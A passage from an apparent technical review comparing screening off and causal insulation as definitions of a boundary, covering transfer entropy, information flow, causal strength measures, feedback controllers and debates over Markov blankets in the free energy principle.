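Here q(v | b) is the average of p(v | do(b), do(e′)) over outside values e′, weighted by p(e′ | do(b)). To calculate the flow, one fixes the boundary, finds the resulting distribution of E, and computes how many bits setting E to values drawn from that distribution conveys about V. In the alternating example, the flow is one bit when V's present state serves as the boundary.

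Their example is a pair of two-valued variables that start in opposite states. In one version, each variable copies the other at every step. In the other, each ignores the other and reverses its own value. Both versions produce the same alternating records, and the transfer entropy is zero in both, but the information flow is one bit in the first and zero in the second.

Fixing a boundary can also create a flow where there was none. Let E be a fair coin toss that reaches the inside by two wires, one of which is the boundary B, and let V be 1 if the wires disagree and 0 otherwise. With both wires intact, V is always 0, even when someone sets E. Holding B fixed makes V equal to either E or its opposite, so the flow is one bit. The inside is therefore totally isolated from the outside but not causally insulated from it.

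If the inside is causally insulated, the flow is zero. But zero flow does not guarantee causal insulation, because the formula weights outside values by how often they occur while the boundary is held fixed. In the earlier example of two variables that copy each other, the formula correctly gives one bit if the experimenter fixes only V's present state. If the experimenter also fixes V's preceding state, E copies a fixed value and no longer varies, so the formula gives zero. Setting E to the opposite value would still change the next V. The definition of causal insulation covers every pair of outside values, however rare, so this case correctly fails it.

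### What each measure is for

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argued that transfer entropy and information flow have different uses, so their sharp disagreement doesn't make transfer entropy a mistake. They applied both measures to cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by the same rule, each using its own value and its neighbours' values. Many automata settle into a repeating background through which small disturbances travel. Researchers call these disturbances particles and had long suspected that they carry the information in the automaton's computations.

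In the alternating example, every cell copies its left neighbour, and the row reads 0, 1, 0, 1 except that one step in a hundred brings a repeated value. On an ordinary step, a cell's own past predicts its next value well, and the neighbour adds about 0.01 bits. When a repeat arrives, the neighbour adds 6.6 bits. The average is the 0.08 bits found above. Transfer entropy computed step by step therefore picks out the moving disturbance, whereas an intervention on the neighbour has the same effect there as in the background, because the rule is the same everywhere.

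Lizier and Prokopenko concluded that information flow describes a system's causal structure, while transfer entropy describes the computation that emerges on that structure. The 2010 journal version also gives conditions under which the two measures converge. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013), which reports the results on particles, accordingly restricts transfer entropy to sources already known to influence the target. On this view, transfer entropy cannot test whether a boundary leaks, because one must already know whether influence crosses the boundary before applying it.

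### Measuring the strength of a leak

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, began from requirements that a measure of causal strength might reasonably meet. They proposed five, without claiming that every sensible measure must satisfy them:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it still satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- If the whole graph is E → V, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information of E and V.
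- The strength of an arrow into V depends only on how V responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of E → V is at least the conditional mutual information of E and V given V's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of the set.

Their measure treats an arrow as a wire. They cut the wire from E to V and feed the loose end with random values that have the same distribution as E but no connection with anything else. The strength is the divergence between the original distribution and the new one. If B contains all other direct causes of V, it is

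Σ p(v, e, b) log₂ [ p(v | e, b) / Σ p(e′) p(v | e′, b) ]

where the inner sum runs over all outside values e′. In their example, older people are more likely to request a vaccine and less likely to benefit from it. Cutting the wire corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and intention.

Janzing and colleagues connected the two definitions of a boundary quantitatively by proving that this strength equals I(V; E | B) plus a term that is never negative and is zero when E and B are independent. If B includes all of V's other direct causes and there are no hidden common causes, any failure of screening off proves that the boundary leaks, and I(V; E | B) gives a lower bound, in bits, on the strength of the leak. Successful screening off does not prove that there is no leak, because I(V; E | B) leaves out more of the leak the closer E and B come to being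 copies of each other.

The measures can be compared on the systems described so far, with all values in bits:

| System | Conditional mutual information | Information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a hole | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Heater with an outdoor thermometer | 0.007 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| V copies an alternating E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| V and E copy each other, with 1% errors | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
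| Lamp and sleeper share a timer | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Door chime with two buttons | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

In the third and fourth rows, V's own past replaces the boundary. In the last two rows, the observational value exceeds the true strength because the conditions for the lower bound fail. The timer is a hidden common cause, and the chime is an effect of the person's button rather than a cause of it.

When copying has occasional errors, as in the fourth row, observation can show which variable copies which, yet transfer entropy still underestimates the influence by a factor of about 15. The underestimate is therefore not limited to perfect copying, an example that Janzing and colleagues concede is "somewhat unfair" because no amount of observation could distinguish it from two variables that reverse themselves.

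Their measure also shows that testing for leaks one at a time can miss them. Suppose three wires carry the same outside bit past a boundary, and V takes their majority value. Cutting any single wire changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero, but cutting all three removes one bit of influence.

### Influence that belongs to no single source

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) questioned in *Information Flows?* whether even a positive transfer entropy measures flow. Their examples use the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree.

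In one example, E is a fresh fair coin toss at each step, and the next V is the exclusive-or of the present E and V. The transfer entropy from E to V is one bit. Neither E nor V's past helps predict the next V by itself, but together they determine it. James and colleagues conclude that the bit cannot be attributed to E, and that transfer entropy overstates the flow.

In the other example, E and B are both fresh coin tosses at each step, and the next value of V is their exclusive-or. E influences V at every step, but the transfer entropy from E to V is zero because V's past contains no information about B. Conditioning on B's history as well raises the measured value to one bit.

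They explain that conditioning on a variable removes information that both sources supply redundantly, but adds information that appears only when one combines them, as with the door chime. Conditioning therefore does not subtract the variable's contribution.

For boundaries, I think these examples carry unequal weight.

In the first case, reversing E reverses the next V, so the inside is not insulated. A reading of one bit correctly signals this, wherever the information is taken to come from. The second case is more troubling because an observer who leaves B out of the analysis would accept the boundary even though E's influence crosses it at every step.

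### Feedback control

A regulator conceals influence more thoroughly than any of these devices. Suppose the indoor temperature is again V = E + H + noise. Unlike the heater with an outdoor thermometer, this one senses the room itself and sets H = −kV. Solving the two equations gives

V = (E + noise) / (1 + k)

With k = 99, the slope of V on E is 0.01, so a night ten degrees colder cools the room by a tenth of a degree. If an experimenter holds H fixed, the slope is 1, and the same night cools the room by ten degrees.

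If we treat the heater as the boundary, it screens off the room from the outdoors. Since V = −H/k, anyone who knows H already knows V, and the outdoor temperature adds no information. This holds for every positive k, so it doesn't depend on the exact match of parameters that defenders of faithfulness consider improbable. It doesn't depend on a perfect sensor either. With the same fluctuations and sensor errors as for the other heater, V and E again share about 0.007 bits given H, for any k, and 2.35 bits with H held fixed.

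The equations describe the room after its temperature has settled. When the process is modelled step by step, a heater that jumps straight to −99V overshoots further each time, so a real heater must adjust gradually. If the heater moves 0.5% of the way towards −99V at each step and the outdoors suddenly becomes ten degrees warmer, the room is at first 10 degrees too warm, then 5.05 degrees after one step, about 2.6 after two, and eventually 0.1. The influence of the outdoors is clear for a few steps after each change, but an observer who takes readings less often will miss it.

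This controller reduces the effect of the outdoor temperature on the room but leaves the two correlated. With a perfect sensor, the room temperature varies by only about 0.05 degrees, but precise enough measurements would still show a correlation of 0.98 with the outdoor temperature. Kennaway simulated a controller that also removes this correlation. It changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. If his variables are mapped onto the heated room, the room's correlation was 0.043 with the outdoors and 0.002 with the heater, both too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between the outdoors and the heater was −0.999.

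The outdoors influences this heater only through the room, so the room insulates the heater from the outdoors. But the room's present temperature does not screen off the heater from the outdoors, since that temperature is correlated with neither. The heater's output reflects accumulated past errors, so only the room's whole history would screen it off. The same loop thus exhibits both mixed combinations, because the heater screens off the room without insulating it, and the room's present temperature insulates the heater without screening it off.

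Experiments on regulated systems can also mislead. An experimenter who warms the outdoors but lets the heater adjust will see almost no change in the room, and so must disable the heater to find out whether the room is insulated. Kennaway points out that in some such systems, a lack of response to an imposed change is itself evidence of a causal connection.

### Directed information

Some recent work still presents transfer entropy as a way to find causes. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) introduces it as an answer to the question of which process is driving and which is responding. Tsur and colleagues are more explicit about what observation can establish. Their subject is directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 after earlier work by Hans Marko:

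I(Eⁿ → Vⁿ) = Σ I(Eᵗ; Vₜ | Vᵗ⁻¹)

The sum covers steps 1 to n. Unlike transfer entropy, it includes any effect of the present E on the present V. Engineers use it to calculate how much information a channel can carry when the receiver can send signals back, and other researchers have applied it to gene networks and neurons.

Directed information yields an exact account of the difference between seeing and setting. If the two series include every common cause, setting E's entire history gives V the distribution

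p(vⁿ | do(eⁿ)) = Π p(vₜ | vᵗ⁻¹, eᵗ)

Observing the same history instead of setting it gives p(vⁿ | eⁿ). Tsur and colleagues show that the average divergence between these two distributions is I(Vⁿ⁻¹ → Eⁿ), the directed information from V back to E. Suppose a restless sleeper sometimes switches on the lamp. A record of the lamp is then evidence about how the person slept earlier, but not if an experimenter controls the switch. The two distributions are the same when V does not feed back to E and nothing outside the record affects both.

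Maxim Raginsky extended the idea to any sets of variables in a causal graph by defining directed information as the gap between observing variables and setting them. For the barometer, the gap is 0.19 bits, which is all the information that the needle and the storm share. If conditioning on other variables that the intervention does not affect reduces the gap to zero, one can calculate the effect of the intervention from observations alone. But checking this requires knowing the graph.

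Estimating directed information is also hard, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. For two binary series with a memory of ten steps, the standard test of whether one influences the other has about 2.1 million degrees of freedom. More data would make estimation easier but would not resolve the alternating example, where the directed information from E to V totals at most one bit, however long the recording. The rate per step therefore falls towards zero, even though E continues to determine every value of V.

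## Markov blankets as the edges of living things, 2013 to 2022

Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a way to predict one variable from others. In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston's paper *Life as we know it* used it as the edge between a living thing and its surroundings, and this idea became part of Friston's free energy principle. Friston and his co-authors defined the blanket by influence in some papers and by information in others, so the difference between causal insulation and screening off came to matter for a theory of life.

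### What the free energy principle needs a blanket for

The free energy principle concerns systems that stay distinct from their surroundings and have settled into a steady state, in which the probability distribution over states no longer changes. According to the principle, the inside of such a system moves, on average, as if it were inferring the state of the outside. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, stress that this only interprets motions the system makes anyway and by itself yields no predictions about them.

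Take a bacterium. Its boundary includes sensory states S, such as receptors that respond to the fluid outside, and active states A, such as the flagella that propel it. Suppose that when half the receptors are occupied, the sugar outside averages 2 units and some enzyme inside averages 5, and that when all the receptors are occupied, the averages are 4 and 9. One can then treat an enzyme level of 5 as a belief that there are about 2 units of sugar outside, and a level of 9 as a belief that there are about 4. Free energy scores such beliefs:

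F = −log p(b) + D[ q(e) ‖ p(e | b) ]

Here q(e) is the distribution over outside states that the enzyme level represents. The divergence D is zero when q matches the distribution over outside states given the boundary's state, and −log p(b) is large when the boundary is in an unusual state.

This reading of the enzyme relies on the boundary in two ways. First, the boundary's state can determine what the inside ought to "believe" only if the inside carries no further information about the outside once that state is known, which is screening off. Second, the inside's motion can depend on the organism's own states alone only if the outside does not act directly on the inside, which is a condition on influence.

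Real organisms meet these requirements approximately at best. Millidge and colleagues point out that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses. Organisms also age and die, so they are never in a true steady state. The mathematics requires their surroundings to be in a steady state too.

### Two conditions under one name

The 2013 paper stated the blanket as a condition on equations of motion, which give each variable's rate of change:

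dE/dt = f(E, S, A) + noise

dS/dt = f(E, S, A) + noise

dA/dt = f(S, A, V) + noise

dV/dt = f(S, A, V) + noise

Each line has its own function f. Under this arrangement, called sparse coupling, the outside E and the inside V do not appear in each other's equations, the outside does not act directly on the active states, and the inside does not act directly on the sensory states. Sparse coupling guarantees causal insulation, because once an experimenter holds S and A fixed, nothing in the last equation depends on E.

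In a 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston instead required that

p(e, v | s, a) = p(e | s, a) p(v | s, a)

in the steady state. This is screening off by a snapshot of the boundary. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed the change and report that the monograph presents screening off as a consequence of sparse coupling. They proved that neither condition implies the other by giving a counterexample in each direction.

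Both counterexamples are linear, with one variable for each of the four parts. In the system that is sparsely coupled but not screened off, each row of the following table gives the influences on one variable's rate of change:

| Influence on | of E | of S | of A | of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| S | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| V | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

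The four zeros are the missing influences that sparse coupling requires. Each −1 pulls a variable back towards its average, while independent noise of equal strength keeps pushing all four away. In the steady state the two effects balance. If M is the table above and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, then

MΣ + ΣMᵀ = −2I

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged, and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All the variables follow bell curves, for which the inverse of Σ shows the conditional independences directly. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse is zero. Solving the equation and inverting Σ gives:

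| | E | S | A | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| S | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| V | −0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The entry for E and V is −12/85, or about −0.14, so the boundary does not screen off the inside from the outside. Given S and A, the two have a correlation of 0.14/0.93, or about 0.15, and share about 0.017 bits of information.

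They are dependent because S and A act on both of them with a delay, like the coin whose previous toss both sides copied.

To get screening off without sparse coupling, Biehl and colleagues weakened the couplings to −1/2 and put a small number c in place of each zero:

| Influence on | of E | of S | of A | of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | c |
| S | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | c |
| A | c | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
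| V | c | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

With c = 0, E and V would have a correlation of about 0.10 given the boundary. A negative c makes each push the other in the opposite direction, which reduces this correlation. It vanishes when c solves

8c⁵ − 4c⁴ − 6c³ + 31c² + 40c + 3 = 0

which has a root near −0.08. The entry for E and V in the inverse of Σ is then exactly zero, and the boundary screens off the inside. But if an experimenter holds S and A fixed and raises E by one unit, V falls by 0.08 on average. As with the heater, an influence escapes notice because something else cancels it. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero for this leaky system, compared with 0.017 bits for the insulated one.

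### An inside cut off from its senses

The later papers also make an assumption about circulation, which Millidge and colleagues explain with a cup of coffee and fully mixed cream. If nobody touches the cup, it is in equilibrium, and a film of its particles would look equally plausible played backwards. If somebody keeps stirring in one direction, the proportion of cream stays the same everywhere, but the film now has a direction. The stirred cup is in a nonequilibrium steady state, which needs a constant supply of energy. Living things need one too, so they are closer to the stirred cup.

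Friston and his co-authors split the motion of any steady system into two components. One moves towards more probable states and offsets the spreading effect of noise. The other, which they call solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. In 2020 Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston assumed that coupling is sparse and that no circulation links any of the system's four parts with another.

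Biehl and colleagues found that these assumptions together prevent the senses from acting directly on the inside. With one variable per part and equal noise, the argument is short. Without circulation between the parts, influences are symmetric, so S acts on V exactly as strongly as V acts on S. Sparse coupling says that V does not act on S. Therefore S does not act on V. By the same reasoning, A does not act on E, and the four parts form a chain:

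E ↔ S ↔ A ↔ V

In such a bacterium, the receptors could affect the interior only through the flagella, and the flagella could affect the fluid only through the receptors. Biehl and colleagues question whether one can still call S sensory and A active.

The chain satisfies both blanket conditions, but this does not make its inside a good model of its outside. In a version with couplings of 1/2, the outside has a mean of s/2 and a variance of 1 when the boundary is in state s. Biehl and colleagues consider a "belief" that the outside has a fixed mean μ, whatever the state of the inside. This belief passes the mathematical test in the 2013 paper, even though its divergence from the correct distribution is (μ − s/2)²/2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which can be arbitrarily large.

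### Friston's restriction

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to a preprint of the critique. They accepted as "generally true" that neither condition implies the other, and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both. They added that one can always fine-tune a system to produce screening off without sparse coupling, but that the principle does not apply to such cases. They conceded that early papers had not made this explicit.

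They also described a form of motion that satisfies both conditions without cutting off the senses. It allows circulation between the outside and the sensory states, and between the inside and the active states, but none between those two pairs. It also requires A to be independent of E, and S of V, given the remaining variables. The following system has this form:

| Influence on | of E | of S | of A | of V |
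|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | −3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| S | 1 | −5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | −5/4 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −3/4 |

Here the outside acts on the senses, the senses on the inside, the inside on the active states, and the active states on the outside. With equal noise, the inverse of Σ has 1 along the diagonal, −1/2 for each neighbouring pair in the order E, S, A, V, and 0 elsewhere. The boundary both insulates the inside and screens it off, so the reply shows that the principle applies to at least one system.

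It does not show that such systems are common. With one variable per part, sparse coupling leaves twelve numbers in the table free, and screening off requires them to satisfy an exact equation. Almost every sparsely coupled linear system therefore violates that equation, in the same sense that almost no system has exact cancellations. Friston's restricted form is narrower still, with only nine free numbers once the noise is given. Someone who rejects cancellations as fine-tuned would need a separate reason to expect these systems in nature.

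### Why equilibrium is the easy case

Physics provides such a reason for systems in equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, derive it from detailed balance, the requirement that every transition happen as often as its reverse. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy:

p(v, b, e) ∝ exp(−energy(v, b, e))

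with energy in units set by the temperature. If the forces act between pairs of variables, and no force acts between inside and outside, the energy is a sum of two parts:

energy(v, b, e) = inner(v, b) + outer(b, e)

The exponential of a sum is a product, so

p(v, e | b) ∝ exp(−inner(v, b)) × exp(−outer(b, e))

Once b is known, one factor depends only on the inside and the other only on the outside. The inside and outside are therefore independent given b, which means the boundary screens off the inside from the outside.

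A wall between a bedroom and the street shows how this can fail away from equilibrium. Suppose the wall contains a heating panel whose temperature B wanders randomly, whatever the air on either side is doing. The panel warms the bedroom air V and the street air E, and both lag behind it:

dV/dt = B − V + noise

dE/dt = B − E + noise

dB/dt = −B + noise

If the noise is equally strong in all three, then given the panel's present temperature, V and E have a correlation of 0.2 and share about 0.03 bits of information. Warm air in the street suggests that the panel was hotter a few minutes ago, so the bedroom is probably warmer too.

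Now suppose the panel is a passive slab that warms the air on each side as readily as the air warms it. The slab is then both a common cause and a common effect of the two air temperatures. Given the slab's present temperature, the first role contributes a positive correlation between them and the second a negative one, as the chime did with the two buttons. At equilibrium these contributions cancel exactly. Symmetry guarantees the cancellation without separate tuning of the coupling strengths.

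### Weakly coupled linear systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often linear systems satisfy the principle's requirements away from equilibrium. They assumed that each variable returns to its average at the same rate and that all influences between variables are weak, which let them expand the inverse of Σ in powers of the couplings. To first order, sparse coupling does give screening off. To second order, with one variable per part and noise as before, the entry for outside and inside is

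−¼ (C_ES C_VS + C_EA C_VA)

where C_ES is the influence of S on E, and so on. Dependence therefore appears at this order whenever the same boundary variable acts on both sides, as the heating panel does.

By the same formula, if the couplings in the insulated counterexample shrank from −2/3 to −0.1, the correlation between outside and inside given the boundary would fall from 0.15 to about 0.005. A weakly coupled system may come close enough to screening off for many purposes, but a weakly coupled organism hardly senses its surroundings or acts on them.

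At second order, Aguilera and colleagues found exceptions in which no boundary variable acts on both sides. One is a one-way loop from outside to senses to inside to actions and back, and another is a boundary with two layers. Stronger couplings generally bring back the dependence through longer routes, except when all couplings are symmetric. The principle also requires that no circulation cross between the parts, which forced the couplings between them to be symmetric even in weakly coupled systems. Aguilera and colleagues consider this unrealistic for living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are typically asymmetric.

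They also objected to a later step in the theory. Friston had related free energy to the average motion of a system given the state of its boundary, but this average discards the system's history and can point in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, the average motion leads away from a resting point, even though the system spirals into it.

### Chaotic and magnetic systems

Friston answered that linear equations describe living systems poorly. So in 2022, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues ran their tests on two standard nonlinear models, both sparsely coupled.

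The first model consists of two coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic for some settings. One variable of each system belongs to the boundary, and the systems interact only through these two variables. The other two variables of one system are the inside, and those of the other are the outside. Friston and co-authors had found a blanket in this model in 2021, but only after replacing its true steady state with a bell curve, which can represent correlations but not the more complicated dependences that chaotic motion produces.

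Aguilera and colleagues instead simulated 10 million trajectories from random starting points, divided the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins, and estimated the conditional mutual information from the counts. The estimate was clearly above zero. However, 25 bins in six dimensions make about 244 million cells, far more than there were trajectories, and sparse counts can create the appearance of dependence. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two uncoupled Lorenz systems, and the result was close to zero. The comparison supports a real dependence, though its exact size is less certain.

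The other model is a kinetic Ising model with six spins, which are variables that can be +1 or −1. At each step one spin updates, and its chance of taking the value +1 depends on a weighted sum of the other spins. Six spins have only 64 joint states, so Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the steady state exactly, without sampling error. They did so for 10,000 random sets of weights at each temperature they tested.

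They measured distance from equilibrium by entropy production, which quantifies how easily a recording of the system can be told apart from the same recording played in reverse. With symmetric weights, entropy production was zero and the boundary screened off the inside exactly. With asymmetric weights, entropy production and the conditional mutual information were both positive and tended to rise together. The dependence was especially strong near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

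The asymmetry must matter, because the symmetric system kept its blanket at every temperature. Lower temperatures make every influence in the model stronger, but that alone cannot explain the pattern. The Lorenz test doesn't provide comparable evidence about distance from equilibrium, because it compared only a coupled pair with an uncoupled one. In both models the inside remained causally insulated throughout, because its equations contain no outside variables.

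### Do larger systems have blankets?

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, argued that screening off could be much more common in systems with far more than six variables, such as a bacterium. They agreed that sparse coupling does not generally imply screening off, and derived the exact condition under which it does. In linear systems of Friston's restricted form, with no conditional independences assumed in advance, an outside variable and an inside variable are independent given the rest exactly when a sum over the sensory variables is zero. Each term in the sum is the circulation between the outside variable and a sensory variable, multiplied by the entry for that sensory variable and the inside variable in the inverse of Σ.

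If each outside variable circulates with only a few sensory variables, and each inside variable has nonzero entries with only a few, most terms in the sum are zero. With 1,000 sensory variables and ten nonzero numbers placed at random in each list, two lists have no nonzero positions in common about 90% of the time, and the sum is zero. With 10,000 sensory variables, this happens about 99% of the time. Heins and Da Costa concluded that sparse coupling is likely to produce screening off as the number of variables grows, provided that both kinds of list stay sparse.

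Much of the argument depends on that proviso. The entries in the inverse of Σ are conditional dependences, so the argument assumes that most boundary variables are independent of a given inside variable in order to show that most outside variables are too. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this assumption is fair depends on prior assumptions about real systems. They suggest that it may hold where interactions are local, as among neighbouring cells.

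Locality may also weaken the argument. In a thin membrane, outside and inside variables that face each other are close to the same patch of boundary, so their lists are likely to overlap, whereas the argument assumes random places. Even if 99% of pairs are independent, a system with 1,000 variables on each side has a million pairs, so about 10,000 remain dependent. The argument would then give an approximate blanket, and one would still need to know how much information crosses it in total.

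For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa also required that the circulation between two variables depend only on those two, since otherwise further terms appear that need not cancel. They left it to later work to check whether realistic models satisfy these constraints. Heins also co-wrote the Lorenz and Ising tests, in which the route through high dimensions is described as "a speculation". Those tests have only six variables each, so they cannot settle it. The derivation shows what follows if the two kinds of list are sparse and overlap only by chance, but not that any organism's lists are like that.

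### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) that the literature had confused two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool of inference and belongs to a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment that exists whether or not anyone models it. Philosophers had been using Friston blankets to decide where minds end, while relying on the mathematics of Pearl blankets.

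The visitor's button on the bedroom door, for example, belongs to the Pearl blanket of the person inside but not to any Friston blanket. Adding variables to a model or removing them may also change the Pearl blanket, even though the physical system stays the same. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish between scientists who make inferences with a model and agents that make inferences within one. They hold that only the second idea could support claims about real boundaries, and that it needs philosophical premises that successful mathematics cannot establish.

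The journal published 35 commentaries, including some on what an intervention would do to a blanket. Friston and colleagues had already addressed causal influence in their 2020 reply to Biehl and colleagues. They define the systems they study partly by the condition that external states do not directly influence internal or active states. They also warn that one cannot find the blanket of a steady state by applying Pearl's rule about parents, children and the children's other parents directly to equations of motion.

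This answer avoids the mistake of inferring insulation from screening off, but it makes the physical edge an assumption of the theory. A biologist writing the equations for a bacterium leaves out direct influences between the fluid and the cytoplasm because of what is known about membranes. If that knowledge is wrong, a snapshot can still show perfect screening off and so fail to reveal the error, as the system with c = −0.08 demonstrates.

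## Blankets defined on transitions and whole histories, 2020 to 2026

In both the heating panel and the insulated system of Biehl and colleagues, the boundary fails to screen off the inside because it acted on both sides earlier, and its present state no longer shows exactly what it did. From 2020, several researchers therefore stopped conditioning on the boundary's state at a single moment. Some looked at how each side's past predicts the other side's next state, and others conditioned on the boundary's whole history. Both changes bring screening off closer to causal insulation, but neither makes the two equivalent.

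### Memories that no longer touch the boundary

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, objected that snapshot blankets rule out ordinary memory. If B screens off V from E at a single moment, then

I(V; E) ≤ I(V; B)

so the inside can share no more information with the outside than it shares with the boundary's present state. Suppose somebody in the street tosses a coin and shouts the result through the open bedroom window. The window then closes, the coin stays on the pavement, and the person in the room remembers the result. An hour later V and E still share one bit, while the closed window shares none with either. The snapshot fails to screen off the inside, although nobody in the street can now reach the person inside.

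An agent can retain a memory that no present sensation causes and that causes no present action. Rosas and colleagues, who credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing the problem, regard such memories as an uncontroversial feature of cognition. A definition of an agent's boundary that rules them out would exclude most of the agents it was meant for.

### Causal blankets

Their alternative starts from a process that an observer has divided into two parts, V and E, with no boundary marked between them. The observer sorts the histories of the outside into groups. Two histories eᵗ and e′ᵗ belong to the same group if they lead to the same forecast of the inside's next state, whatever the inside's own history:

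p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ, eᵗ) = p(vₜ₊₁ | vᵗ, e′ᵗ)

The sensory variable Sₜ records only which group the outside's history belongs to. The active variable Aₜ does the same for the inside's history, with histories grouped by what they predict about the outside's next state. The pair (S, A) is the causal blanket.

If the street lamp has 100 brightness settings, and the sleeper wakes with probability 0.9 after any setting above 60 and with probability 0.1 after any other, S has only two values. If the sleeper reacts only to two bright steps in a row, S records whether the last two steps were both bright, so it can depend on steps before the latest one. If nothing in the room affects the lamp, A has a single value and carries no information.

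These groups are the coarsest that keep all the predictive information. Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part process has exactly one such blanket, apart from relabelling. The process need not be in a steady state, and its next state may depend on the distant past. The summaries also preserve the transfer entropy in each direction. In a discrete-time version of Friston's sparsely coupled system, the procedure recovers the original sensory and active variables, provided that all the permitted influences are present.

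Because every division has a causal blanket, having one is no evidence of a real boundary. An observer could put the lamp and the sleeper's left foot on one side and everything else on the other, and this division would have a causal blanket too. The divisions differ in how much dependence their blankets leave over, which Rosas and colleagues measure by

I(Vₜ₊₁; Eₜ₊₁ | Vᵗ, Eᵗ)

The remainder is the information the two next states share once both histories are known. Noise common to both sides is one source. If a fresh coin toss sets both V and E at every step, the remainder is one bit and the causal blanket is empty.

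Synergy is another source of the remainder. Suppose V and E are each 0 or 1, and at every step the pair moves at random, except that an even sum stays even and an odd sum stays odd. Each variable on its own is then a fair coin toss, whatever came before. But the previous sum and the next V together determine the next E, so the remainder is again one bit.

Slow sampling can also add to the remainder. If someone resets the lamp at random every minute, the sleeper responds within seconds, and the observer takes one reading a minute, the lamp's whole influence is counted in the remainder. A large remainder can therefore come from a confounder, from synergy or from a real influence that acted too quickly for the observer's sampling rate.

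The remainder and the two transfers add up to a measure of integrated information, which is the distance between the actual process and a pair of processes that ignore each other. Rosas and colleagues conclude that a process with a large remainder is a poor candidate for description as an agent exchanging sensations and actions with its surroundings. (Integrated information is also the basis of a theory of consciousness, which Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, connects with the free energy principle through the probabilities of whole histories.)

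Rosas and colleagues show that if the remainder is zero, the histories of the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket's history. Their proof works for (S, A) because S depends only on the outside and A only on the inside. They state the result more broadly, for any sufficient summary of the two histories, but that version can fail. For example, if V and E are both fresh coin tosses, neither helps to predict the other, so a record of "V OR E" counts as a sufficient summary. Conditioning on that record makes V and E dependent, just as conditioning on the door chime made the two buttons dependent.

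Despite its name, a causal blanket is a tool for prediction. Rosas and colleagues warn that when some variables are hidden, a causal blanket does not support counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen under an intervention. For example, if E copies a hidden coin flip one step late and V copies it two steps late, the procedure classifies E as a sensory variable, even though intervening on E would not change V.

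Even when every variable is recorded, the causal blanket can miss an influence. For example, when V copies an alternating E, S has a single value and the causal blanket is empty, even though E determines V.

### Conditioning on the boundary's whole history

Sparse coupling does not guarantee that the boundary's present state screens off the inside from the outside, but it comes much closer to guaranteeing that the boundary's history does. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argued that there is rarely reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often reason to expect them to be dependent. They argued that independence given the history of those states needs only mild assumptions.

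The derivation is short in discrete time. Suppose that E and S at the next step depend only on the present E, S and A, that A and V at the next step depend only on the present S, A and V, and that the noise in the first pair is independent of the noise in the second. The transition probabilities then split into two factors:

p(eₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, vₜ₊₁ | eₜ, sₜ, aₜ, vₜ) = p(eₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁ | eₜ, sₜ, aₜ) × p(aₜ₊₁, vₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, vₜ)

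The first factor does not contain the inside and the second does not contain the outside. Multiplying the transitions for all n steps keeps them apart:

p(eⁿ, sⁿ, aⁿ, vⁿ | initial states) = F(eⁿ, sⁿ, aⁿ) × G(vⁿ, sⁿ, aⁿ)

Once the histories of S and A are known, F depends only on the outside's history and G only on the inside's. The inside and outside histories are therefore independent given the boundary's history and the initial states. The same step gave screening off at equilibrium, starting from a sum of energies, but here it works however far the system is from equilibrium.

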